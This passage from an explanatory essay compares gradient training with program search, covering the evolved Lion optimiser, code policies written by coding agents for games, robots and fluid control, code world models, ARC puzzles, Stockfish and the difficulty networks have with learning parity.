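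An evolutionary search that started from AdamW did better than random search or tuning AdamW's constants, even though each of those used four times as much computation. A single evolutionary search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but about 89 per cent were equivalent to earlier ones, so only 20,000 to 30,000 had to be run. Each run took up to 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU chips. The whole search, including repeats and restarts, used about 3,000 chip-days.

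The target training runs were more than 10,000 times larger than those in the search. In many searches, programs eventually got worse on a test about 500 times larger than the small one, even as they kept improving on the small one. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on a series of larger tasks, each about ten times the size of the previous one, and dropped those that failed to beat the baseline.

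The program they selected still contained clutter. They removed an arcsine and a clipping step because the results were no worse without them, and a hyperbolic cosine because its output was never used. Three other statements divided a number by the square root of its own square, which leaves only its sign. What remained is Lion. With g as the current slope, η as the learning rate and λ as the strength of the shrinkage, its default form is

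c = 0.9m + 0.1g

w ← w − η × (sign(c) + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

The first line mixes the remembered slope with the new one. The second shrinks the weight a little and moves it by η in the direction that lowers the loss, however steep the slope is. The third updates the memory, which changes more slowly than the mixture. If m is 0.5 and g is −2, c is 0.25 and the weight goes down by η, ignoring the shrinkage. If g is −5, c is −0.05 and the weight goes up by η. In both cases m stays positive, so a single surprising slope can reverse one step without erasing the memory.

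The value 0.99 is partly a human choice. The evolved program updated its memory in two stages with the constants 0.899 and 1.109, whose product is 0.997. Chen and colleagues rounded the constants to 0.9 and 1.1, which gives 0.99.

Lion stores one number per weight, half as many as AdamW. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it raised the accuracy of one image classifier from 75.5 to 77.4 per cent and cut the training needed for some others to as little as a fifth. Google adopted it for a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements. But on their largest language dataset, Chen and colleagues found no difference between Lion and AdamW in how well the trained models predicted text.

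### Independent comparisons of Lion

Later comparisons found smaller advantages. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested 11 optimisers on language models with up to 1.2 billion weights, tuning each optimiser separately. They concluded that many claims of a twofold speedup reflected a badly tuned AdamW, since adjusting only the learning rate in one popular recipe could double AdamW's speed. Lion and the other optimisers that treat each weight separately were on average less than 1.2 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW.

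Lion's performance also depends on the batch size, the amount of data the network processes before each update. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) found in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* that Lion did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens and much better with 131,000. At 262,000, it was in a group close behind the two best methods. The improvement makes sense because a small batch gives a noisy estimate of the slope, and noise can flip the sign of c. Chen and colleagues had already found that Lion worked better with large batches.

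The fastest methods in Wen and colleagues' tests, including the hand-designed Muon, treat each matrix of weights as a whole. These methods were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for the smallest models, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion weights. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needs 10 to 15 per cent less data than AdamW to reach the same loss. In the small experiments of *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon won every comparison on equal data. Measured by elapsed time, however, it did worse than AdamW on language models, because its own calculations took up over half the training time.

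Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the 45 functions used in the search that found Lion could not express advanced matrix methods such as Shampoo, a forerunner of Muon.

*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes another evolutionary search that found sign-based updates, this time combined with terms like those in AdamW. This gives some support to Lion's central idea. But the search scored candidates on training runs of only 500 steps, and the rule it found gives more weight to recent slopes than AdamW usually does, which may not suit longer training.

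### Language models that write learning rules

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, is a harder setting for this kind of search. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) did not test direct evolution of symbolic programs because it takes too much computation. They note that a single run of the search that found Lion needed 30,000 evaluations, and that in reinforcement learning each evaluation usually requires a computationally intensive simulation.

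Several projects have since replaced random mutations with edits proposed by a language model, as in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) searches for complete update rules without building in two standard ideas, the actor-critic design and temporal-difference learning. In an actor-critic design, one part of the system chooses actions and another estimates how well they will turn out. Temporal-difference learning corrects each estimate using the next one. The evolved rules were competitive with established algorithms on a range of tasks.

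*RLDISCOVER* (2026) starts from the code of three widely used algorithms, SAC, PPO and DQN. It edits several interacting parts of the code together and does most of its training on promising candidates. The evolved versions learned better than the originals and completed some tasks that the originals failed. Google DeepMind has also used AlphaEvolve to search for learning rules for games with hidden information, according to a summary of *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*. One result, VAD-CFR, is a new variant of an established method that learns by reducing regret over past choices.

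Independent searches in *RLDISCOVER* repeatedly produced the same kinds of change, including error measures that adapt and limit the effect of outliers, and learning targets that shift during training. This repetition is weaker evidence than it would be in AutoML-Zero, which used random mutations, because the searches may share ideas that the language model learned in its own training.

### Learning rules that are neural networks

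A learning rule can also be a neural network. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) trained such a rule, which determines both what an agent predicts and how it learns from the predictions. The training used only toy environments, but agents that used the rule also learned to play Atari video games to some extent.

Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) published a larger version in *Nature*, titled *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Many agents learned in many environments, and gradient training improved the network that determined their updates. The rule trained on 57 Atari games, Disco57, outperformed all existing rules on that benchmark. *Paper Notes* (2026), an online summary, gives its score as 13.86 on a scale where 1 conventionally stands for a human player. Disco57 also worked on benchmarks it had not been trained on, including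 the dungeon game NetHack, and a rule trained on a wider set of environments did better still.

This rule goes further beyond human designs than Lion does, but it is a file of weights, so nobody can read what it does the way they can read Lion's three lines. To find out, the researchers had to study the predictions it makes agents learn. Some of these predictions anticipate large rewards, or how random the agent's choices will soon become.

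### How far the searches moved from human designs

AutoML-Zero started from nothing and reached techniques that people had known for years, while the search that found Lion made small changes to the best human practice. Chen and colleagues say Lion is most closely related to signSGD, a hand-designed optimiser from 2018 that also uses only the sign of the slope.

The difference in testing time helps to explain this. Lion's search could spend 20 minutes on one candidate, enough time for an AutoML-Zero core to score at least 2.4 million. A search has time to explore far from known designs only if its tests are tiny, and tiny tests don't show the benefit of techniques that matter mainly in large networks. Training runs that use less compute but still reliably predict large-scale results would therefore help more than a better way of generating candidates.

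None of these searches has replaced gradient descent. Lion couldn't have, because it takes the slope as an input, and the evolved versions of SAC, PPO and DQN modify algorithms that train neural networks by gradient descent. AutoML-Zero is more informative, because its main experiments didn't supply slopes or require programs to use them, yet the best program calculated them. This suggests that gradient descent is hard to beat among programs of a few dozen simple instructions on small classification tasks. It is little evidence about longer programs, or about rules that need loops, which AutoML-Zero's language didn't have.

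## Programs found by search that act and predict

Lion is useful only for training networks, but a code policy or a code world model works without one. Coding agents (language models that write, run and revise programs) have recently produced such programs for games, simulated robots and fluids. Their scores are hard to compare with those of trained networks, because a program may have had an object detector, a simulator to plan with, or practice that the network didn't have.

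### Text games

*AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini-2.5-Flash, one of Google's smaller language models, to write complete policies for 16 one-player text games. Each policy is a Python function that receives the board as text and returns a move as text. The search keeps earlier versions of the policy and chooses which one Gemini should revise next. A policy scores 0 if it makes an illegal move. Otherwise it scores 0.5 + 0.5r, where r is the reward at the end of the game, between 0 and 1. The search could run for up to 256 rounds per game and took 89.4 on average.

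| Game | Code policy | GPT-5.2-High | Gemini-2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2048 | 0.912 | 0.745 | 0.378 |
| Fifteen puzzle | 0.597 | 0.183 | 0.103 |
| Peg jump | 1.000 | 0.429 | 0.682 |
| Minesweeper | 0.940 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Bandit | 0.459 | 1.000 | 0.201 |
| Mean of all 16 games | 0.870 | 0.844 | 0.707 |

On average, the code policies beat GPT-5.2-High, an OpenAI model set to reason at length before each move. But they scored higher in only three games, lower in five and tied in eight. Without peg jump, a form of solitaire, GPT-5.2-High would lead by 0.872 to 0.861. GPT-5.2-High played each game only five times, to save money, while the code policies played 20 times, so a difference like 0.850 against 0.867 in Sokoban means little.

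The search had improved the code policies by playing each game, whereas GPT-5.2-High got only a prompt. But the policies cost almost nothing to run, while the test games of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-High together cost about $640. These figures exclude the cost of Gemini's calls during the search.

In the bandit game, the player has to find out by trial which of several options gives the most reward. Textbook strategies for such problems take only a few lines of code, so the poor score probably means that the search missed a good short program.

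For two-player games, Lou and colleagues used a program only to check whether a move is legal, and Gemini, a neural network, chose the moves. They didn't try to write whole policies because a player who has to anticipate an opponent often needs to search through possible moves during the game. The legality checkers made no mistakes in test runs of 145 games. Using them, Gemini-2.5-Flash won 56.3 per cent of its matches against the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro and lost 38.2 per cent.

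Some of a code policy's competence may come from computation it does during the game. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026), language models received the rules of unfamiliar games and wrote players for them. Unrestricted programs solved 99 per cent of the games, while programs with capped loops and a limited set of operations solved 40 per cent. Network weights written directly by the models solved 27 per cent at the first attempt and 42 per cent with feedback. Capped loops leave little room for trying out sequences of moves, so much of the unrestricted programs' success probably comes from planning, which is easy for a program that contains the exact rules.

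### Atari games

Atari 2600 games are a standard test for reinforcement learning, and they require a player to interpret a moving picture. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) had OpenAI's coding agent Codex write policies for 57 of them. Codex got no hints as it worked, and its instructions prohibited training a network or reading a game's source code. Some policies received the screen as input, and others received the console's 128 bytes of memory. Codex had to write its own code to find the ball or the enemies.

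In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Weng describes an early program that predicted where the ball would land and moved the paddle there. It scored 387 and then got stuck, because the ball kept following the same path without hitting any more bricks. Codex added a rule that aims slightly off-centre when the program hasn't scored for a long time, which raised the score to 507. A correction for fast, low balls raised it to 839, and two adjustments for the end of the game raised it to 864, the maximum.

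Breakout is one of the best cases. The table gives the median score over all 57 games, where 0 usually stands for random play and 1 for human play. PPO trains a neural network from rewards.

| Method | After 1 million steps | After about 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, from the screen | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Codex, from console memory | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| PPO, OpenAI Baselines version | clearly lower | 0.88 |
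| PPO, CleanRL version | clearly lower | 0.92 |

The programs therefore needed less practice to become moderately good, but had no advantage later. Weng counts only steps in the game, not the computation Codex used to read logs and write code. Codex had presumably also learned about Atari games from its training data, whereas PPO started with no knowledge of them. Results differed greatly between games, which the median does not show. The programs were relatively strong in Asterix, Bowling and Tennis, and PPO was much stronger in Atlantis, Video Pinball and Road Runner.

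Scores can be misleading, as in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which a character climbs ladders and avoids skulls to collect keys. One run reached 400 points with a fixed route of 86 short action sequences that hardly depends on what is on the screen. The route works because the game reacts the same way each time. Weng warns against reading it as a general policy for the game.

Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, made the task easier by supplying the objects. A separate program, OCAtari, turned each frame into a list of objects with their positions and sizes, along with velocities worked out from consecutive frames. A language model then wrote a policy, watched it play one game, and revised it, for up to 20 games. In Pong, an early version moved the paddle to the ball's current height and kept arriving late. The revision aimed at

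target height = ball height + 5 × the ball's vertical speed

and halved the distance at which the paddle stops moving, from 8 pixels to 4. The result in the next game went from losing by 8 points to winning by 18.

These policies scored higher than PPO on all six games tested when PPO was trained for 100,000 steps. When PPO was trained for 20 million steps, it scored higher on three of the six and lower on the other three. However, Ahmed and colleagues report the score from the best single game in each run, which favours lucky results. Across all 360 games played, 72 per cent of scores were below the same run's earlier best, so the last version of a program was often not the best one.

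The finished program took 11.4 microseconds to choose an action, compared with 76.5 microseconds for the PPO network and 1.29 seconds for a language model that picked each action itself. The 11.4 microseconds cover only running the policy's code, not producing the list of objects it takes as input.

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether programs that play Flappy Bird still work after the game's physics changes. All three of their best programs survived stronger gravity and a narrower gap between the pipes unchanged. When a program failed in another condition, adjusting only its numerical constants restored full survival in three of five cases. No adjustment helped when gravity pointed upwards, because the program then needed different rules.

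### Simulated robots

The Ant task uses MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and rewards a four-legged robot for walking forward. Weng reports that Codex first wrote a program that swung the legs using sine waves and corrected the robot's posture. This gait scored about 2,290, and further tuning raised the score to 3,162. Codex then added short-range planning. Before each step, the program tried small changes to the gait in a copy of the simulator and used the best one. The score rose to about 6,000, which Weng describes as common for deep reinforcement learning.

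At one stage the planner simulated 48 sequences of eight steps, or 384 steps, for each real step. The total of about 106,000 practice steps doesn't include these simulated steps. The planner also depends on a human-written simulator whose physics match the test exactly, which the builder of a real robot wouldn't have. The gait's 3,162 points are therefore better evidence of what a short program can do on its own.

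*EvoPolicyGym* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) set stricter conditions. Each coding agent had 128 practice episodes on each of 16 tasks, and a server scored the final policy on 32 episodes that the agent never saw. GPT-5.5 came first or second on every task. On the two-legged BipedalWalker, its policy scored 249, Claude Opus 4.7's scored −16 and random actions scored −101. In DoorKey, a small maze with a locked door, GPT-5.5 and Claude wrote policies that scored above 0.98, while two other models' policies scored 0. Whether the search finds a working policy can therefore depend on which model proposes the programs.

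The only baseline in Wang and colleagues' table of scores is a random policy, so the table doesn't show how these programs would compare with trained networks. On Ant, three of the four agents scored between 983 and 990. In the usual version of the task, a robot that just stays upright for 1,000 steps gets about 1,000 points, so these three agents may hardly walk.

For continuous movement, Ahmed and colleagues split the work between a language model and a numerical search. The model writes formulas that turn the joint angles, speeds and elapsed time into a list of features, including rhythmic terms such as sin(ωt). A search that needs no gradient then fits a matrix W that converts the features into forces:

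action = W × features, limited to the allowed range

On nine of ten MuJoCo tasks, the controllers beat program-writing methods that plan with a learned model. On six, they also beat a planner that used the true simulator, so an exact world model was not enough for that planner to match them on those tasks. A reader can follow the formulas, but W is a table of fitted numbers.

A search may need to solve easier tasks before it can solve hard ones. In *COvolve* (2026), a language model writes policies and a series of increasingly difficult environments. When the model had to write a policy directly for the hardest environment, it consistently failed, even with several rounds of revision. Two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and QR-DQN, also had almost no success on the harder environments. Both kinds of search apparently got too little partial credit to begin improving.

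### Controlling fluids

Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, made one of the fairest comparisons with trained networks. Their 13 tasks include reducing drag on a cylinder and smoothing waves on a thin film of liquid. The coding agent got the same observations, actions, rewards and number of simulation steps as three reinforcement learning methods. The agent was not allowed to use a neural network or copy the simulator for planning.

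The best code controller beat the best trained network on eight tasks, tied on two and lost on three. In turbulent flow through a three-dimensional channel, the code controller reduced drag by almost 40 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent for the network. The agent could stop a poor controller early, and only the steps already run counted against the budget, so it could test more controllers than if it had to complete every run. The budget excludes the language model's computation, which cost an average of $11.90 per task for the main agent.

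The controller for the liquid film is short enough to give in full, with rounded constants. It uses flow measurements from just upstream of each jet, where the normal value is 1:

- m is the average measurement minus 1.
- s is the last measurement minus the first.
- k is the middle measurement minus the average of the first and last.
- e is the last measurement minus 1.

It combines these into a description of the wave's shape,

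σ = m − 0.585s + 0.922k − 0.228e

and sets the strength of jet j to

−0.348 × 0.95ʲ × (σ from eleven steps earlier) + 0.026

The result has to stay between −1 and 1. The controller ignores very small values, and at each step it moves the jet only 16 per cent of the way to the new setting.

Suppose three measurements are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0, so a small wave is passing. Then m is 0.067, k is 0.2, and s and e are zero, which gives σ = 0.25. Eleven steps later, the target for a jet with j = 0 is about −0.06. The delay gives the wave time to travel from the sensors to the jet. When Garnier and colleagues moved from five jets to ten, the agent kept this structure and changed a few constants, reducing the delay to eight steps.

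Other transfers were harder. A controller for flow around a cylinder scored −0.618 when used unchanged in a flow with a higher Reynolds number, which makes the wake less regular. Further search raised the score to 0.243. On the original cylinder task, giving the agent measurements from the whole flow instead of a few sensors lowered its best controller's score from −0.124 to −0.333. The extra information could in principle have allowed a better policy, but it also gave the search many more formulas to consider.

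On the original cylinder task, the best network scored 0.0005, slightly better than the code controller. In a test five times longer than usual, the PPO network lost control of the flow, while the code controller and a network trained with SAC remained stable.

### Code world models

A code world model can learn from very little data. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, started from less than a minute of human play. A language model wrote hundreds of small programs from this recording, each for one regularity, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". Each program i assigns a probability pᵢ to every possible next value of, say, the player's speed, and the model combines them as

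p(next value) ∝ p₁(next value)^θ₁ × p₂(next value)^θ₂ × …

The symbol ∝ means that the products must still be scaled to add up to 1. Gradient training fits the weights θ, and the system then deletes programs with low weights.

Suppose the player's speed can be −2, 0 or 2. One program gives these values probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 because the left button is down. Another gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 because there is a wall in the way. If the weights are 1 and 2, the products are 0.008, 0.064 and 0.001, so the model gives a probability of about 88 per cent to the player standing still. A program that doesn't apply gives every value the same probability, so it doesn't affect the result.

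The table compares PoE-World with other methods. In Pong, the scores are the player's points minus the opponent's. The 100 points in Montezuma's Revenge are for collecting the first key.

| Method | Practice | Pong | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100,000 steps | −21 | 0 |
| WorldCoder, a single program with a planner | a demonstration and up to 3,000 steps | −17 | 0 |
| PoE-World with a planner | a demonstration and up to 3,000 steps | −12 | 100 |
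| PPO | 20 million steps | 17 | 0 |

PPO needed over a million steps to overtake PoE-World in Pong. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also mention Diamond, a neural world model that, after almost 100 hours of observations, still sometimes predicts that the player will walk through a wall. But Diamond learns from pixels, while PoE-World relies on OCAtari to find the objects. The researchers had to repair OCAtari by hand for each game, which they say made it impractical to test all the Atari games.

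PoE-World is also less reliable than its scores in the table suggest. In a separate test on Montezuma's Revenge, the planner succeeded in five of nine attempts. On random frames from that game, the model predicted 76 per cent of the properties of moving objects correctly, but got the whole next observation right only 31 per cent of the time.

PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge has over 4,000 lines of code. WorldCoder's has fewer than 100, but it wrongly lets the player fly and shoot. At forty characters per line, PoE-World's model takes up about 160 kilobytes. The original game fits on an 8-kilobyte cartridge, so given an emulator for the console, the game's own code is an exact model about a twentieth as long. PoE-World's program is longer and less accurate because the search uses only the objects and what happens to them, without access to the code that produces them.

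In Pong, a policy was easier to find than a good model. Ahmed and colleagues ran PoE-World in their own tests, where it scored −17. Their code policy, which simply aims ahead of the ball, scored +18 without a human demonstration.

Board and card games suit world models better, because a language model can read their rules. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach and colleagues (2025) tested their system on ten games, including four they had invented. It matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on nine. Murphy (2026) explains the method in a talk, *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making*. A language model receives the rules in English and a few recorded games, and writes a function that returns the next position. Each recorded move becomes a test. In noughts and crosses, for example, the function has to return the board with the new cross in the right square. The language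 model uses failed tests to correct the function. The system then plays using the finished function and a standard planner. Gemini had no planner, so the comparison is between two whole systems, not just a program and a network.

Hidden cards make the task harder, because the program also has to infer what the other player might hold. Murphy says gin rummy was too hard even when the system had access to the hidden cards during training. Without that access, the system sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to get the code right.

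A wrong model of a game with chance can also pass a test that only checks whether each result is possible. In Murphy's example, the game uses a four-sided die but the program models it as six-sided, so every recorded roll is possible under the wrong model. A test that uses probabilities can distinguish the two models, since the correct one gives each roll a probability of 1/4 and the wrong one gives it 1/6. After 20 rolls, the data are about 3,300 times more probable under the correct model.

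### Abstract puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, tests whether a system can find a new rule from a handful of examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. ARC suits program search because most of the rules are short and an answer must match the correct grid exactly. Producing one particular 10 × 10 grid in ten colours by chance would require about 332 bits of lucky guesses.

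Johan Wind won the first public competition in 2020 with a program that combined 142 handwritten grid operations in short chains until the results fitted the examples. It solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt had the language model GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs per puzzle and reported solving half of a public set.

A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. Eric Pang reached 26 per cent on it with a language model and a growing library of programs, an idea from DreamCoder. Jeremy Berman reached 29.4 per cent by evolving instructions in English instead of Python. Berman's instructions may be easier to read than code, but they need a large language model to interpret them.

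Trained models have since scored far higher. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scored 95.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, measured GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 62.7 per cent with the set-up it uses to compare models, and 99.9 per cent with one that includes features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. No program search without a trained model has come near these results, even though Chollet designed ARC so that memorised knowledge would help as little as possible.

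### Chess

The chess program Stockfish allows an unusually direct comparison, because its developers replaced one readable part with a neural network and kept the rest. Stockfish searches possible moves and uses an evaluation function to judge the positions it reaches. Until 2020, people wrote that function by hand, with rules about material, pawns and king safety. Anyone could suggest a change to the program. Volunteers' computers then played thousands of games between the old and new versions, and the developers kept the change if it made the program stronger.

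This process is a program search in which people propose the candidate programs. It improved Stockfish by more than 700 points on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength, while the code stayed roughly the same length. A 700-point lead means an expected score of about 98 per cent against the older version. The gain includes improvements to Stockfish's move search as well as its position evaluation.

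In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added an evaluation network with about 10 million weights, small enough to run on an ordinary processor. In their tests, it gained about 90 Elo points, or an expected score of 63 per cent against the version with the handwritten evaluation. Stockfish examined fewer positions because the network takes longer to evaluate each one, but it still played better. The developers removed the handwritten evaluation altogether in 2023.

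The early networks were trained on positions that Stockfish had scored by searching ahead with its readable, handwritten rules. The network takes up about 20 megabytes, far more than the few thousand lines of code it replaced. Years of careful testing had not found the best evaluation function, but the handwritten one was already good enough for superhuman play.

### Images and language

Short programs have done much worse at recognising things in photographs. In one small project, two researchers built a detector for a type of flower out of parts that a person could name, such as petals and the disc at the centre. It was right 76 per cent of the time on a test where guessing would have scored 50 per cent. A single small network that they trained in the usual way reached 92 per cent.

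The detector also mixed code with trained networks. Its parts were small networks, and a much larger one had first cut the photographs into segments. It was an early prototype, so it is weak evidence about what a longer search might find. But it shows that dividing a system into nameable parts can reduce accuracy, even when gradient training produces the parts.

Code can recognise objects when the pictures are simple enough. Weng describes a policy for the first-person shooting game VizDoom that identifies monsters and supplies by colour and shape. It averaged 557 points over ten games, but Weng gives no score for a trained network to compare it with. He says he can't imagine a coding agent solving ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with Python code and no neural network.

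The tests of code policies mostly avoid open-ended language. Lou and colleagues left out nine games in which players write free text, such as Mafia, where players try to get each other to reveal who is lying. Short programs can hold a limited conversation. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, looked for keywords and turned people's statements into questions. It could keep some people talking for a long time, but it couldn't answer questions about what they had told it. There is still no program without a trained network that comes close to a modern language model in open conversation.

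## Why gradient training and program search succeed on different problems

Code policies can play Pong, but nobody has written one that recognises dogs in photographs, which trained networks do easily. Yet some rules that fit on one line of code are almost impossible for networks to learn. Much of the difference between gradient training and program search comes from how much information each trial gives the search and whether small changes to a candidate have small effects.

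### What one trial reveals

Backpropagation computes the slope of the loss for every weight, using about three times as much computation as running the network once. The small version of GPT-2 has 124 million weights, so estimating these slopes without backpropagation, by nudging one weight at a time and measuring the loss again, would take 124 million additional runs.

A search that doesn't use gradients could instead change all the weights in a random direction and keep the change if the loss falls. With 124 million weights, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the steepest one is typically 1/√124,000,000, or about 0.00009. A small random step therefore changes the loss about 11,000 times less than a step of the same length in the direction of steepest descent, and half the time it increases the loss.

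Testing a discrete program gives the searcher only a score. If the score has 1,000 equally likely values, it provides about 10 bits of information. If the test is pass or fail and only one candidate in a million passes, each result provides about 0.00002 bits on average, because the searcher already knew that the candidate would almost certainly fail.

Gradients are useful only because networks with nearly equal weights behave almost alike. In programs, a small edit often changes behavior a lot. The test "n % 2 == 0" is true for even numbers. Changing the 2 to a 3 changes the answer for half of all whole numbers, and there is no program in between that changes it only slightly.

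Coding agents get more information from each trial because they read logs and error messages as well as scores. The language model that wrote a Pong policy for Ahmed and colleagues changed the aim after reading in the log that the paddle kept arriving late. The log was far more informative than a score of −8, but interpreting it requires a trained network.

### Parity

Suppose each input has 50 bits, and the label indicates whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd number of ones. Writing down the subset takes 50 bits, one for each position, and the rest of the program is a line that counts the ones in the subset and checks whether the total is odd.

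Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah showed in 2017 why gradient training has such trouble with this problem. Write the label h(x) as +1 or −1, let p(x) be the network's output, and let g(x) be the rate at which the output changes with one particular weight. If the loss is half the average squared error, the slope for that weight is

average of p(x)g(x) − average of h(x)g(x)

Only the second term depends on the hidden subset. There are 2⁵⁰ possible subsets, and their parity functions behave like perpendicular axes, so by a version of Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of the second term, summed over all subsets, equal the average of g(x)². If g has a typical size of 1, the second term is typically about 2^(−25), or 3 × 10⁻⁸. A slope estimated from N examples has a random error of about 1/√N, so training would need around 2⁵⁰ examples, or 10¹⁵, to detect this signal above the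 noise.

The signal is much larger if the hidden subset is known to be small. There are 19,600 ways to choose three positions out of 50, so the typical signal can be as large as 1/140.

Experiments agree with the theory. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained small networks on parities of random subsets, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing within a reasonable time. Boaz Barak and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks do learn the parity of k bits out of n when k is small, in a number of steps that grows roughly as n^k. Accuracy stays at chance for a long time and then rises suddenly, although measurements inside the network show steady progress before the jump.

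Blind program search gets no partial credit on parity either, but it can try all 2⁵⁰ subsets in 13 days at a billion per second, and 100 examples are enough to rule out practically every wrong one. Gaussian elimination, the school technique for solving simultaneous equations, is much faster. Each example gives one equation in 50 unknowns, so about 60 examples almost always determine the subset, and the calculation takes roughly 125,000 steps. The algorithm is a dozen lines long and uses no gradient. Elimination fails if a small share of the labels are wrong, and cryptographers believe that no fast method exists for that case.

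When the subset contains all 50 bits, the program is just "sum(x) % 2", and an enumerator would find it very early. Whether a network learns this parity depends on the random weights it starts with. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues showed in 2024 that gradient training learns it efficiently when each starting weight is +1 or −1, but that adding enough random noise to those weights prevents this.

Partial credit makes parity easy. With bits written as ±1, the parity of three bits is the product x₁x₂x₃. An earlier paper by Abbe and colleagues studied targets such as

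x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

in which each term adds one bit to the previous term. A network can pick up x₁ first, then use it to find x₂, and so on, so training succeeds on "staircases" much longer than any lone product it could learn. Noam Wies and colleagues obtained a similar result in 2022 by including the running parity after each bit in the training data. The network then has to learn only how to combine two bits, many times over.

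### Photographs

Almost every cue in a photograph gives some evidence by itself about what the photograph shows. A patch of orange fur makes "tiger" slightly more likely, and green grass makes "sofa" slightly less likely. The gradient is therefore useful from the first step of training, and the network can gradually get better at detecting cues and combining them.

The 2012 ImageNet contest showed how large this advantage was. The contest supplied about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories and allowed each entry five guesses per test picture. AlexNet, a network with 60 million weights, missed the right category 15.3 per cent of the time. The best entry using hand-designed features, which researchers had worked on for decades, missed it 26.2 per cent of the time.

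A program that weighs many weak cues can't be very short unless the cues follow from something simpler. Storing a one-byte strength for each of 10,000 cues takes 10 kilobytes, before any code to detect them. Nobody has proved that a short recogniser doesn't exist, though, and a proof is unlikely because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable.

François Chollet, who created ARC, similarly describes a trained network in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* as a chain of simple, continuous geometric transformations, which works well for perception but poorly for step-by-step logic such as carrying a digit in addition. He estimates that a network would need tens of thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn to land a rocket on the moon, whereas people can work out a solution from physics and succeed in one or a few attempts.

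### Minimum-description-length networks

Chollet's argument about addition does not distinguish what a network can represent from what gradient training finds. Nur Lan, Michal Geyer, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir separated the two in 2022 by training small recurrent networks without gradients. These networks read one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward.

One task uses strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aaabbb". The network has to predict the next symbol. It can't predict when the first b will come, but after that b it can predict every remaining symbol, including the end of the string. An exact solution needs only a counter that goes up by one for each a and down by one for each b.

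An evolutionary search added and removed units and connections and changed the weights. It scored each network by minimum description length, here the bits needed to describe the network plus the bits needed to encode the training strings using its predictions. The networks it found were tiny, and Lan and colleagues proved that several of them are correct for strings of any length. Others handled strings with three matching blocks, and one added binary numbers. So networks can add exactly, and the difficulty is getting training to find ones that do.

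Gradient training can't optimise this score directly, because the number of bits in a weight jumps as the weight changes. Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction. Excluding punctuation, the weight 1 takes two bits as 1/1, while 0.7382 takes 25 as 3691/5000. The usual substitutes, L1 and L2 regularisation, penalise large weights, so they penalise 1 more than 0.7382.

In a 2024 paper, Lan, Chemla and Katzir set the weights of a standard recurrent network by hand so that it handled the a's and b's perfectly, and found that this network was not an optimum of the usual training objectives, with or without L1 or L2 regularization. Matan Abudy and colleagues reported in 2025 that gradient training moves such networks away from the exact solution. This makes sense because a finite sample contains no very long strings. The network can lower its loss a little by fitting accidents of the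 sample, such as which lengths are common, even if it then fails on strings of a thousand symbols. Under the description-length score, those adjustments add more bits to the description of the network than they save in encoding the data.

Large networks also take shortcuts on arithmetic, according to *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2026). The paper breaks a calculation into small mappings from a few input digits to one output digit, and presents evidence that language models tend to learn the simplest mappings that fit the statistics of their data. For example, the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, while a middle digit can depend on a carry from far to its right. A bias toward simplicity can therefore keep a network from learning the correct algorithm when a simpler rule fits most examples.

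The evolutionary search has been practical only for very small networks. No one has used it to find an exact network for a task like translation, and it isn't clear what "exact" would mean there.

### Whether code policies generalise better

Researchers who write code policies often claim that their programs keep working in conditions they weren't trained for, while networks fail. In 2025, Amirhossein Rajabpour, Kiarash Aghakasiri, Sandra Zilles and Levi Lelis re-examined this claim in a position paper, *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*. Lelis advocates code policies and also worked on the Karel study by Carvalho and colleagues.

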